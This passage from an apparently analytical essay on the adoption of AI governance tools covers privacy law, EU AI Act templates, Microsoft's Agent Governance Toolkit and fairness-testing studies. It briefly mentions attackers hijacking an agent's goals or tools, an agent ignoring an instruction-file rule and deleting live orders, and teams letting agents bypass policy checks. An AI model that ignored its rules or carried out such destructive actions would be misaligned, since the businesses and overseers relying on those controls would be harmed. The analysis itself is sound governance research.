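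Of the three, the dependency-update tool best avoids the problems that fairness toolkits have. Some indirect evidence that such automation has become routine comes from Robbes and colleagues, who suggested that coding agents do little routine upkeep partly because simpler bots already handle it. This doesn't show how much of the bots' use is due to automation and how much to default settings. A good test would compare similar projects before and after a hosting site switched on a security feature for some of them, counting both how many left it on and how many acted on its warnings.

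Research on AI practitioners gives better evidence about legal duties. The 2026 review compared four surveys in which practitioners consistently ranked privacy as the most important concern, and it attributes this to existing privacy laws. European practitioners often said they had learned about the subject through the EU's data protection regulation. Laws appear to make people aware of a duty, but the improvised fairness tests in finance and healthcare suggest that they less reliably ensure the work is done well.

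Legal duties can also cause delay if the instructions for meeting them come late. The EU AI Act provides for a simplified technical documentation template for small companies, but it still wasn't available when Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos wrote up their study, about 18 months after the act became law. The start-up had to either wait or write full documentation that it might not need.

### Agent-governance toolkits

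Software that enforces rules on agents could avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on developers remembering to use it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) announced one such product, which is open source. Microsoft presented it as a response to risks such as attackers changing an agent's goals or getting it to misuse its tools.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes seven packages that work with five programming environments. One package is a policy engine that intercepts every action before the agent carries it out. If an agent at the online shop from the earlier examples tried to run a command that deletes old orders from the live database, the engine would check the command against the shop's rules and block it. A rule in an instruction file might not prevent the deletion,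 because the agent could ignore it.

Public information about the toolkit comes mainly from announcements and commentary, not from data on its use. An announcement shows that a tool is available, which is the lowest of the five stages of adoption. Star or download counts would add little, for the reasons above.

Useful data would show what share of a company's agent actions pass through the engine, how often it blocks one and what happens next. One team could install the toolkit with rules so loose that they never block anything. Another could start with strict rules, get tired of the interruptions and let agents bypass the rules. Both teams would appear in the download figures.

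The engine automates checking, but somebody still has to write the rules. The shop has to decide whether an agent may issue refunds, up to what amount, and who can approve an exception. Someone with authority has to be responsible for these decisions, and many organisations in the other studies had no such person. Developers would also have a reason to avoid the engine if a rule blocked ordinary work, though they would benefit directly from one that prevented an accidental deletion.

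### Tools that became routine

Some governance tools do become part of normal work. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, studies up to 2022 mostly describe individual enthusiasts who tested models for fairness when they had time or after a public scandal. Many studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures, specialist jobs and wider use of toolkits. Some teams now consider possible bias while they are still deciding what to build, and some keep internal databases of failures that users report.

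This is evidence that teams do sometimes use governance tools. But 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, while only three observed people in their workplace and two ran controlled experiments. The claim that practices have become routine therefore rests largely on what practitioners told researchers, and people who care about the subject are probably more willing to take part. The later studies also mostly involved different people from the earlier ones. One researcher did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this change in attitudes may not have changed their daily work.

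The review also cites Voria and colleagues as finding that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where their organisation supports it. If the citation is to the survey of 181 practitioners, the point about organisational support is hard to justify, because such support had no significant link with use in that survey.

In the more detailed examples, an organisation had changed someone's job or found a second use for the tool. Langfuse also helped the start-up's developers trace errors, so they had their own reason to keep it running. Some practitioners in the review had performance targets that included documentation, which gives them a reason to keep it up to date when other work is more urgent. Such targets can also encourage them to write more pages than anyone will read, and several studies in the review raise the concern that documentation is becoming a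 compliance exercise.
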